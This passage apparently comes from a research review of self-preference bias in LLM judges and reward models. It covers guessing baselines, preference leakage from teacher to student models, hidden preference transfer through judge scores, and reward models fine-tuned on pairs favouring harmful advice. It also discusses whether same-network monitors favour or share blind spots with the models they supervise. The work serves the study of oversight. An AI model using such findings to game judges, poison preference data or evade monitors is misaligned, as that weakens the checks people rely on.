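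Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, suggested that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. The researchers asked models which of two news summaries they had written and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time, and the models that recognised their summaries best also preferred them most. However, the fine-tuning could have created this link, because a model trained to pick its own summary from a pair may keep doing so when the question changes. The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, but these don't rule out that explanation because none of them taught a model to pick its own summary.

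Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a different explanation: judges favour text that they find predictable, and a model's own text tends to be predictable to it. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers, and measured self-preference as

bias = (share of votes for its own answer that the judge agrees with) − (share of votes for the other answer that it agrees with)

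GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers and 42.5% of the votes against them. The difference, 0.52, is its bias score, the highest of eight judges.

This measure can give an unbiased judge a high bias score. Suppose a model's answers are better than its rivals' in 95% of pairs, and voters pick the better answer 90% of the time. A judge that always picks the better answer would agree with 99% of the votes for the model but only 32% of the votes against the model, because most of the votes against the model are mistakes. The judge's bias score would be 0.67. GPT-4 won 88% of the votes in the real data, so some of its score could have arisen this way.

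### Pretrained and post-trained judges

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to remove the effect of answer quality by comparing each judge with three reference judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3:

score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the reference judges give them

For example, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The reference judges gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen's score was −2.2 points, a slight preference against its own answers. Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, so a comparison between Qwen and Llama alone might suggest that Qwen favours itself.

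In the main experiment, pairs of models wrote answers of at most 200 words to 500 requests from AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary requests to an assistant. Each model then judged every pair of answers in both orders, and the answer with the higher average probability won. The prompts for pretrained judges included two example judgements. Adding examples to the prompts for post-trained judges changed their win rates by only a few points, so the difference in prompts probably matters little.

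When pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version judged each other's answers, the pretrained model's self-preference score was 25.6 points and the Instruct model's was 0.2. Chen and colleagues conclude that self-preference already exists after pretraining and that post-training does not make it worse. If so, the preference would come mainly from pretraining.

They also found that larger judges scored much lower. In a comparison of two pretrained Llama models, the 8B judge scored 21.6 and the 70B judge scored 0.4. Among Qwen 2.5 Instruct judges, all compared with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the score was 41.7 at 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 at 14 billion.

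### What a guessing judge would score

A judge that guesses gives its own answers a win rate of 50%, however good or bad they are. Its score is therefore

score of a guessing judge = 50 − win rate from the reference judges

A judge that picks at random chooses its own answers half the time, so without any preference for them it scores +25 if they really win 25% of the time and −25 if they win 75%. A weak model writes worse answers and judges less reliably, so it can easily appear to prefer its own answers.

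The published figures imply the following win rates for the two Llama checkpoints:

| Judge | Own win rate, by this judge | Own win rate, by reference judges | Score | Score if it guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 43.8% | 18.2% | +25.6 | +31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 82.0% | 81.8% | +0.2 | −31.8 |

The pretrained judge chose its rival's answers in about 56% of pairs, and it scored lower than a judge that guessed at random would have. Even with no self-preference, it would score 25.6 if it guessed on about 80% of the pairs and agreed with the reference judges on the rest.

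Guessing lowers the Instruct judge's score instead. If that judge guessed on a fifth of the pairs and otherwise agreed with the reference judges, it would score −6.4. It actually scored +0.2, so the 6.6-point difference would be self-preference. We therefore can't tell from the two scores which checkpoint favours its own answers more.

The effect of model size has the same problem. The smallest Qwen judge scored 41.7, which is exactly what a judge that guessed would score if its own answers won 8.3% of the time. That win rate is plausible for a model with half a billion parameters against one with 70 billion.

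Another difficulty is that all three reference judges are post-trained. Suppose people prefer the Instruct model's answers 70% of the time, but post-trained models prefer those answers 82% of the time because they overrate the polished manner of an assistant. An Instruct judge with the same bias would score 0, even though it overrates its own answers by 12 points. An unbiased pretrained judge, which agreed with people, would score +12. The method in *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also relies on agreement among judges, and the paper acknowledges that a consensus keeps any bias that most of the judges share.

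Chen and colleagues checked their reference judges against human annotators on 100 pairs of answers from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 8B Instruct. The judges preferred the larger model's answer 66% of the time and the annotators 63%. The two groups agreed on 74% of the pairs, compared with 54% expected by chance. But both models were post-trained, so this check can't show whether the reference judges overrate post-trained answers in general.

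In a smaller comparison that is less affected by guessing, Chen and colleagues tested three judges built on the same pretrained Qwen 2.5 32B but post-trained differently, each against Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The ordinary Instruct version scored 2.6 points. The other two, which are reasoning models that write out their thinking before they answer, scored 0.6 (QwQ-32B) and 4.8 (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B). The distilled model's score is the easiest to interpret because the reference judges gave its answers a win rate of 49%, so guessing could add at most one point. QwQ's answers won 92.4% of the time, so its score could not have exceeded 7.6. These results suggest that some post-trained judges have a modest self-preference, but with 500 requests, a gap of two or three points between judges could be due to chance.

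### Rewriting both answers in one style

If a judge favours its own style, rewriting both answers in a single style should reduce the preference. Chen and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers, and left it out of the reference judges. When it rewrote the answers of the two pretrained Llama models in an "attractive" style, the 8B judge's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 and the 70B judge's from 3.3 to 1.4. With a humorous style, the score of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct fell from 8.4 to 5.9. The researchers take the remaining preference as a sign that content matters as well as style.

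Guessing could explain much of this improvement too. DeepSeek-V3 writes far better than pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so its rewriting may have improved weak answers. If the 8B model's answers won 31% of the time before rewriting and 43% afterwards, a guessing judge's score would fall from 19 to 7 without any change in its preferences. Chen and colleagues checked that rewriting preserved meaning by comparing numerical representations of one model's answers before and after. That check can't detect a change in quality, the problem Zheng and colleagues had foreseen.

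A better test would measure how the rewriting changes the judge's votes on pairs written by two other models. If the judge's own answers lose more of their advantage than answers from equally good models do, style partly explains self-preference.

### A baseline for uncertain judges

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a baseline that corrects for guessing. They took pairs in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and recorded the probability that the judge voted for it anyway. Then they replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to the same rival answer, and asked the judge again:

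surplus = P(vote for its own losing answer) − P(vote for another model's losing answer)

A judge that guesses gives both losing answers a probability of 50%, so its surplus is zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, with 9 datasets and 16 models. On average, the measured self-preference fell to 10.4% of its original value. In about half of the experiments, it was no longer statistically significant.

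Their results for Qwen 2.5 Instruct judges use Chen and colleagues' AlpacaEval data. The rival in every row of this table is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The third column is calculated from the two figures the paper reports.

| Qwen 2.5 Instruct judge | Votes for its own losing answer | Votes for other models' losing answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
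| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The half-billion-parameter judge was guessing, as its original score suggested. Larger judges voted for their own losing answers less often than smaller ones did, but the rate at which they voted for other models' losing answers fell much more. Self-preference measured against that baseline therefore increased with size. The 32B judge was about twice as likely to vote for a losing answer if it had written the answer itself.

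The baseline also changes the result for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored only 0.2 against its pretrained version. In the same pairing, it voted for its own losing answers 40.8% of the time, 11.6 points more than for other models' losing answers. It therefore appears to favour its own answers despite the low original score. However, Roytburg and colleagues used only post-trained judges, and the comparison between pretraining and post-training remains open because nobody has applied their baseline to the pretrained Llama judge.

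The surplus may still partly reflect differences in quality. When a strong model loses, its answer may be a near miss, while other models' losing answers may be much worse, so even a fair judge would vote for its own more often. Roytburg and colleagues examined this on three tests with checkable answers, in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. When they used only the two models closest in accuracy to the judge, the average surplus of the 32B Qwen judge fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, which is about the size of the standard error. The 72B judge's surplus fell from 12.8 to 7.9, about twice its standard error. The evidence for self-preference in large judges is therefore weaker than the table suggests, though it doesn't disappear.

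The surplus was negative for the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had studied. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own losing summaries than for those of other models. The comparison summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so GPT-4 may have found them better. Even so, the result removes much of the support for the idea that GPT-4 favours summaries because it recognises them as its own.

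Judges that favour their own answers don't seem to strongly favour other models from the same company. If they favoured their whole model family, leaving other models from the judge's family out of the comparison should have increased the surplus, but it hardly changed.

### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score twenty models' answers to 100 requests on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers qualified as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the twenty models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders, and a vote counted only if the same answer won both times.

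Many judges change their verdict when the order of the answers changes, which lowers the number of votes that count. To account for this, the researchers also showed each judge pairs of answers from two other models and chose one answer in each pair as the target. They then subtracted the share of pairs in which the target won in both orders from the share in which the judge chose its own answer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, for a score of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% and the target in 42.2%, for a score of −0.23.

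Language models used as judges do not all favour their own answers. Eight of the models did, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had scores close to zero. Some judges were too unreliable for their scores to mean much. Seven were less than 80% accurate on pairs in which one answer was clearly better, and several of those did little better than guessing. Of the thirteen that reached 80%, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. Zhang and colleagues found a similar spread when they compared judges' ratings of themselves with the ratings other judges gave them. GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher than the others did, and GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower.

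Closely related models can also score quite differently. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 0.02 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.23, although they differ in architecture as well as training. Two post-trained versions of Qwen3 235B, one of them a reasoning model, had closer scores of 0.09 and 0.12.

The subtraction used by Yang and colleagues can't remove general preferences for style or length, although they say it does. Suppose a judge prefers answers with bullet points. In pairs from two other models, the target has more bullet points about as often as it has fewer, so the preference cancels out. But if the judge's own answers are full of bullet points, they will win more often, and the subtraction won't correct for that. A positive score could therefore reflect a preference for a certain style, regardless of which model wrote the answer.

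The equal-quality pairs are also less equal than the threshold suggests. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap that the researchers allowed between two answers. If both models score LongCat's answers too low, a judge that scores those answers correctly will seem to favour them. Having the other nineteen models vote on the same pairs would show whether they also prefer LongCat's answers.

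To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice as the verdict. They hoped this would make a familiar style less influential. In four judges with high scores, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average fall for the other three was less than 20%. The judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers.

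Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict is less dependable. In this study, doing so sometimes increased the score slightly. Roytburg and colleagues likewise found that it helped some judges but increased the surplus of several Qwen judges.

### Recognising authorship

A judge could favour its own answers because it somehow identifies them as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with material that had no personal writing style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Their choices still differed enough that a simple classifier could name the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

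The models then rated all the sets on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. Chae and colleagues controlled for how strict each judge was and how well each model's sets did in general, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The average self-preference was 0.003 points, effectively zero. With those two judges included, it was 0.18. A further analysis of all ten judges found no significant average preference but large differences between judges, so individual judges may still favour or disfavour their own sets.

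In a second experiment, the researchers told each judge that a set was either "your own selection" or from "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The same set scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, while its true origin made almost no difference. All ten judges showed this effect. Compared with their unlabelled ratings, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "other" label.

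The effect also appeared with research proposals that the models wrote and a separate model then rewrote in a common style. The "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12, so it didn't make judges more generous on every criterion.

These results show that judges respond to claims about authorship, but not that they recognise their own work without being told. Panickssery and colleagues had seen a similar effect in one of their two sets of summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was falsely labelled as their own. Developers can avoid this source of bias by leaving authorship out of the prompt. That is harder when a model reviews and improves its own draft within one conversation, because the conversation already shows who wrote it.

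### Predictable text and shared mistakes

A judge can favour its own answer without recognising it. Wataoka and colleagues measured each answer's perplexity, which is lower when the judge finds the text more predictable. Most of the judges for which they could calculate perplexity chose the more predictable answer more often than people did. Among pairs of answers with similar differences in perplexity, it made little difference to most of these judges whether an answer was their own.

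This would explain how a judge can favour its own answers without recognising them, and the bias would also extend to answers from other models that write similarly. However, the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest measured bias, and most of their judges were early chat models such as Vicuna and Koala. The later story experiment by Nik Khah and Bahreini found at most a slight preference for predictable text, which post-training changed little.

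Chae and colleagues consider their results evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet they gained no advantage. But they did not measure perplexity, and every selection used sentences from the same list. Their experiment may rule out a preference for familiar choices of story material, but not for familiar wording, which it didn't test.

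Judges can also favour answers that contain their own mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without the correct answers to consult. To see which models thought alike, the researchers also gave them the questions in multiple-choice form and calculated

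similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction for chance matters because accurate models often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probabilities the models give each option.

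Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, since strong models resemble strong judges. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they were still significant. For instance, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's, although the Llama model got 51% of the multiple-choice questions right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

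As with reward models, shared mistakes could cause this bias without any preference for the backbone's own style. The study can't establish how much of the bias comes from such mistakes, because models that make similar mistakes may also write alike.

Roytburg and colleagues' data offer a partial test. In one analysis, they compared the judge's wrong answers only with another model's answers that had reached the same wrong result. If shared mistakes fully explained the surplus, it should have vanished, but it was still 11.8 points for the 32B Qwen judge and 7.9 for the 72B one. Something in the reasoning or wording of their own answers must also have made these judges more likely to choose them.

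## Judges that differ only in their fine-tuning

Most of the judges compared so far differ in both pretraining and post-training, so a difference between their judgements could come from either. Researchers can separate these causes better by fine-tuning copies of one network differently, or by fine-tuning two networks on the same data, and then checking whether the judgements differ.

Fine-tuning could change a judge in two ways. It could shift the judge's standards, so that it scores answers differently no matter who wrote them, or it could make the judge favour answers from related models. These invented scores for stories by two models, A and B, contain both effects:

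| | Stories by A | Stories by B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Judge B | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Judge A scores the stories two points higher on average, which is a difference in standards. Favouritism appears in the gap between the two authors' scores. A's stories lead B's by 1.5 points with judge A but only 0.5 with judge B, so the two judges together favour their own stories by one point. The table can't show how much of that point comes from each judge.

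Part of that point could still come from a difference in standards, for example if judge A gives higher scores to stories with more dialogue and A's own stories contain a lot of it.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) separated strictness from favouritism in real judgements. GPT, Claude and Gemini judges labelled the same answers, some of which came from their own model families. After subtracting each judge's overall strictness and each answering model's average, the researchers concluded that favouritism did not explain the labels on which the judges agreed.

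*Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges on its panels favored answers from their own model families, but that much of this favoritism was associated with a preference for predictable text. The judges gave a typical token about a 50% probability in answers from their own family and 25% in answers from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

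### Two models fine-tuned on the same data

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on UltraChat-200k, a collection of about 200,000 conversations that ChatGPT generated. They then measured each model's self-preference against the other, using the score from their main experiment. The last column adds the two scores.

| Versions compared | Llama's score | Qwen's score | Sum |
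|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 10.5 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| Instruct versions from Meta and Alibaba | 6.1 | 7.6 | 13.7 |
| Both fine-tuned on UltraChat | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

(The paper's text calls the first two pairs "Instruct", but win rates elsewhere in the paper match only the second, so the first is presumably the pretrained pair.)

The sum is easier to interpret than either score because the reference judges' win rates cancel out. Llama Instruct gave its own answers a win rate of 54.0%, and Qwen Instruct gave those same answers 40.3%. The sum is the difference between these two rates, 13.7 points, regardless of any bias in the reference judges. Guessing also has little effect on the scores for this pair, because the reference judges rated the two models' answers almost equally, at 47.9% to 52.1%. A judge that guessed would score only about 2 points above or below zero.

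After Meta and Alibaba post-trained the two models separately, the gap between them was about as large as it had been after pretraining, while training on shared data removed about three-quarters of it. This is direct evidence that fine-tuning data affects self-preference.

The fine-tuning also changed the judges' answers, so this result doesn't show that their standards converged. Two models that learned from the same conversations probably write more alike, which gives them less to disagree about when they judge. The UltraChat models may also be worse judges than the Instruct versions, and if both guessed more often, that too would move the sum towards zero. Having the UltraChat models judge the Instruct models' answers would hold the answers fixed and show whether the judges' standards had converged.

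Chen and colleagues take the remaining self-preference as a sign that differences from pretraining may persist. But if the two judges disagreed on a quarter of the 500 pairs, the standard error of the sum would be about 2.2 points, so a sum of 3.2 could easily be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input. Pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each gave their own answers more attention than the other model gave them. Since these models share their pretraining, post-training must have caused the difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra attention contributes to self-preference, but they didn't test whether changing the attention would change the verdicts. A judge could also attend closely to an answer because it has found a mistake.

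### Judges trained to have different characters

Developers now train assistants to have a particular character, meaning a stable set of values and dispositions. In the LessWrong forum post *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) compared judges trained to have different characters. All the judges scored the same stories, so the writing could not explain differences between their scores.

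The judge's character shifted its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Sharing a family with the author also didn't help a judge recognise the author's character. A judge's character therefore mainly changed its standards, which agrees with Chae and colleagues' experiment on story ingredients.

Garg's concern is the use of language models to supervise other models. Earlier studies suggest that a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can, which is a reason to choose a monitor built on the same network as the model it supervises. Such a monitor might also share that model's values and blind spots. Garg's result suggests that explicit favouritism is a small part of this problem, but a monitor could still miss a fault that isn't a fault by its own standards.

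The effect of a shift in a judge's standards depends on which stories' scores it changes. Adding half a point to every story's score makes no difference to an assistant trained on the scores, but adding it only to stories with happy endings will teach the assistant to write happy endings. Garg's forum post reports a single study of stories, so its findings need to be repeated on other kinds of text.

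### When the judged model learns from the judge

A judge may also favour a model that has learned to write like the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied this by fine-tuning the models being judged and leaving the judges unchanged. They had three "teachers", GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of one pretrained model, either Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. These "students" differed only in which teacher had written their training data. The teachers then judged pairs of students.

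The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge than with the other student's teacher:

excess for one student = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

The leakage score is the average of this excess for the two students. In one comparison of Mistral students, GPT-4o's student had a win rate of 55.1% with GPT-4o as judge and 36.8% with Gemini as judge. The average of those two rates is 45.95%, and 55.1% is 19.9% higher than that. Gemini's student had a win rate of 63.2% with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o as judge, an excess of 16.9%. The leakage score is therefore 18.4%.

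When there are no ties and the students are about equally good, the score nearly equals the difference between the two judges' win rates for one student, which is 18.3 points here. The score is therefore also close to the sum of Chen and colleagues' two self-preference scores. Like that sum, it doesn't show which judge the bias comes from.

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the average scores on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0:

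| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

A preference for certain kinds of writing fits the results better than a fixed bonus that each judge gives its own student, because the effect of a preference depends on how the two students' writing differs. If the bonuses were fixed, the score for a pair would be roughly the sum of two bonuses. The Mistral results for GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama would imply bonuses of about 4 points from GPT-4o, 20 from Gemini and −4 from Llama. Claude's bonus would then have to be about 7 points to fit its result with GPT-4o but about −8 to fit its result with Gemini. The results for the Qwen students lead to the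 same contradiction.

Other results from Li and colleagues support this interpretation. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The students had therefore picked up distinctive features from their teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. It fell less for Llama and Gemini, from 18.8% to 14.6%. Removing distinctive formatting had about the same effect, and changing the wording had a smaller effect.

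### Three kinds of relatedness

In the main experiment, the judge and the teacher were the same model. Li and colleagues also tested two looser relationships between the two, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
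| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the teacher had learned from the judge. For example, a Mistral model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's answers wrote the training data for a new Mistral student, which GPT-4o then judged. The student was never trained on GPT-4o's own writing, but the bias was almost as strong as in direct training. These three scores are too close to rank, since rewording the judge's prompt alone moved one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%.

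In the family tests, the judge was another model from the teacher's family. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed some bias, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed little. Li and colleagues attribute the older models' lower bias to differences in architecture and training data. It could also reflect their weaker judging, since two judges that guessed at random would have a bias score of zero.

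In preference leakage, unlike inheritance through a reward model's weights, the judge doesn't change. The student picks up the judge's preferences from training text, so the two need not share any pretraining. A developer can avoid leakage by choosing a different judge or different training data.

The two routes can combine in a reward model built on Tülu 3, because GPT-4o supplied both example answers and preference labels for Tülu. Leakage through labels seems weaker than leakage through answers. When Li and colleagues trained students with DPO on preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o or Gemini, the leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. But they first fine-tuned the DPO students on human-written data, which may explain part of the difference.

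When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with other data, the leakage score rose with the teacher's share. They found no clear threshold below which the leakage disappeared, so even a small share of a judge's text can affect the score.

### Judges with a known preference

All these experiments start from preferences that researchers can only infer. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave judges a preference for a particular animal, such as sloths or otters, by fine-tuning or in the prompt. They then checked whether the preference affected the scores the judges gave to lists of invented words or numbers that never named the animal.

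The students were Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Qwen3 1.7B, and each judge was a copy of its student's model. A student wrote eight lists for each prompt, and the judge scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. Reinforcement learning then made the higher-scoring lists more likely. Kim and Choi also trained a second copy of the student with a judge that preferred a different animal, and compared the two students to isolate the effect of the preference.

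The animal affected the scores in nearly every combination of model, animals and type of list. Judges of invented words favoured letters from the animal's name, and judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller ones. The students' own preferences shifted less reliably, with a statistically significant shift in 17 of 46 usable combinations. Where Kim and Choi found one, it changed the relative probability of the two animal names by only about 2% to 18%. Few students gave different answers when asked about animals.

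Kim and Choi confirmed that the shift came through the judges' scores. In two of the combinations, they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. The students trained as much as before, but the shift disappeared.

Some of the effect came from the animal's name rather than from a preference for the animal. When Kim and Choi changed "love" to "hate" in the judge's prompt, most of the preferences for number size stayed the same. They also fine-tuned judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and differed only in which one was preferred. These judges learned the preference, but its effect on their scores was only a quarter to two-fifths as strong. A researcher who gives a backbone a known preference therefore needs to control for the words used to teach that preference.

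Sharing a model also mattered more than sharing a family. Judges from the other family still showed the trait in their scores, but Kim and Choi detected no significant shift in their students. They also detected none with eight-billion-parameter judges, including those from the student's own family. These judges showed the preference in their scores for different lists, which did little to shift the student. This resembles Malik and colleagues' result for Tülu, but the causes may differ because Kim and Choi's judges scored text by its probability instead of with a scoring layer.

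### Reward models with altered preference data

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further fine-tuned two Skywork-V2 reward models, which have a scoring layer and are built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. They used 1,000 preference pairs in which the label favoured harmful medical or financial advice over sound advice. They then tested the models on 799 pairs from eight fields, including law, sports and home safety.

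Before the harmful training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful answer. Afterwards, it preferred that answer in 87.6% of pairs when trained on medical data and 97.6% when trained on financial data. Training on a single field thus shifted its standards broadly. In a control that rewarded the politer of two sound medical answers, the reward model chose harmful advice in only 9.5% of pairs. The model's average score on RewardBench 2 fell by about 5 points after the harmful training, so someone looking only at that average could miss the change.

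The control also cut the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones from 37 points to 3, though their order mostly stayed the same. Puri and Prakash traced this to the hidden state at the final token, where the two kinds of answer became much more alike after either harmful or polite training. Only harmful training made the hidden states of harmful answers line up better with the scoring layer than those of sound answers. The scoring layer hardly changed, so almost all of the new preference was in the weights that came from the backbone.

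Puri and Prakash also trained the backbones themselves on the same pairs using DPO. Llama then gave the harmful answer a higher probability per token than the sound one in 66.8% to 71.2% of pairs, up from 24.8%, and Qwen did so in only about 30%, up from 22.5%. They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models, but the measures aren't equivalent. For the language models, they measured the answers' probabilities instead of DPO's implicit reward, so the figures still include the original model's preference for sound advice.

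A thousand pairs reversed a preference that the reward model had learned from 26 million, while Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma on agency and communion. Fewer pairs were probably enough in the first case because each one contradicted the existing preference, while ordinary preference data contains little about love or freedom. How long an inherited preference lasts may therefore depend more on whether the new data contradicts it than on the amount of data.

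None of these experiments gives a backbone a known preference and then trains it as a reward model on ordinary data. Christian and colleagues call the interaction between pretraining biases and later training data underexplored. Researchers could test it directly by fine-tuning two copies of one checkpoint towards opposite preferences, using closely matched text, and then training both as reward models on the same comparisons. Any lasting difference in their scores would have to come from the earlier fine-tuning. Repeating the test with more comparisons, or with comparisons that oppose the preference, would show what it takes to remove the preference.

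## Preference for long and heavily formatted answers

Almost every pair of answers in ordinary preference data differs in length, and many differ in formatting. Training on such pairs could easily create or change a preference for long or heavily formatted answers. Long answers and lists are also often better, so a high score for them may be correct. To find a bias, researchers need pairs in which the extra length or formatting does not improve the answer.

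### How JudgeBiasBench adds a bias to an answer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built such pairs for a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. For each of twelve biases, they drew 500 answer pairs from a collection in which people had marked the better answer. For style biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. In an example of the formatting test, the better answer states only that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the worse one presents the opposite conclusion in bold under the heading "Analysis Summary".

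Rewriting can accidentally turn the worse answer into the better one, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs and kept only those where it agreed with the original human label. That left 291 pairs for length and 304 for formatting. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that the originally better answer was still better in 97 of them. The rate was lower for formatting pairs, at 14 of 16.

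The benchmark's measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

sensitivity = pairs judged correctly before rewriting but wrongly after / pairs judged correctly before

Excluding pairs that a judge got wrong from the start only partly separates bias from poor judgement. A reward model that scores the better answer only slightly higher will change its choice more easily than one with a wide margin, even if both give formatting the same weight. A high sensitivity rate can therefore reflect a strong preference for formatting or a weak ability to recognise quality.

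### Reward models from three stages of post-training

JudgeBiasBench includes three reward models that Malik and colleagues released, built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and on two of its post-trained descendants. Nine of the twelve biases apply to reward models. The other three involve the order of the answers or text placed around them, which are absent when a reward model scores one answer at a time.

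| Bias | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 31.8% | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Formatting | 38.4% | 35.2% | 40.4% |
| Concrete detail | 38.2% | 18.9% | 14.8% |
| Citations and authorities | 11.7% | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Confident tone | 20.6% | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Emotional tone | 9.3% | 8.6% | 12.4% |
| Agreement with the user | 18.8% | 19.8% | 20.5% |
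| Gender | 35.2% | 32.5% | 33.5% |
| Race | 43.1% | 39.3% | 55.0% |
| All nine | 26.6% | 23.3% | 25.0% |

(For gender and race, the researchers put a statement such as "I am a woman" in front of the better answer. The high figures may partly reflect a dislike of irrelevant openings, since the test has no neutral statement for comparison.)

Length and formatting are among the strongest biases in all three reward models, but neither bias rises or falls steadily with post-training. No two models differ by more than about 8 points on either one, and with roughly 240 pairs behind each figure, differences that small could be due to chance.

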